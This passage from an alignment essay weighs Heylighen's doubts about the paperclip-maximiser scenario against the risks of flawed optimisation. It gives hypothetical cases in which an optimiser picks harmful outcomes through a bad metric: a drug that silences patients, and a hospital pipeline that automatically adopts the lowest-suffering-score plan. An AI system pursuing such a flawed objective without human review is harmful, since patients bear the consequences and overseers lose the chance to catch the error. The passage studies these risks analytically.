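The best-known scenario about a misguided objective is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen thinks this describes language models poorly, because they have no drive to preserve themselves, get their goals from users' prompts, and absorb many human values from the text they learn from. He also argues that nobody could compute a realistic utility function, because the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly as the relevant variables interact. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that expected utility theory can't fully describe many AI systems in use, because those systems are highly approximate.

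The evidence on preferences partly supports Heylighen. A model isn't strictly maximising one fixed score if its choices change when it can answer "no preference" and its favourite outcomes don't improve its work. His argument about computation is less reassuring, because an optimiser can do harm without evaluating every possible outcome. In the example of the drug that silences patients, it does harm by using a flawed metric to choose among only 10,000 options.

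The optimiser can also be a whole procedure that uses a language model, rather than the model itself. A hospital could ask a model with no goals of its own to propose thousands of treatment plans, score them with separate software that estimates total suffering, and automatically adopt the plan with the lowest score. The hospital would then adopt that plan even if the model would have advised against it.
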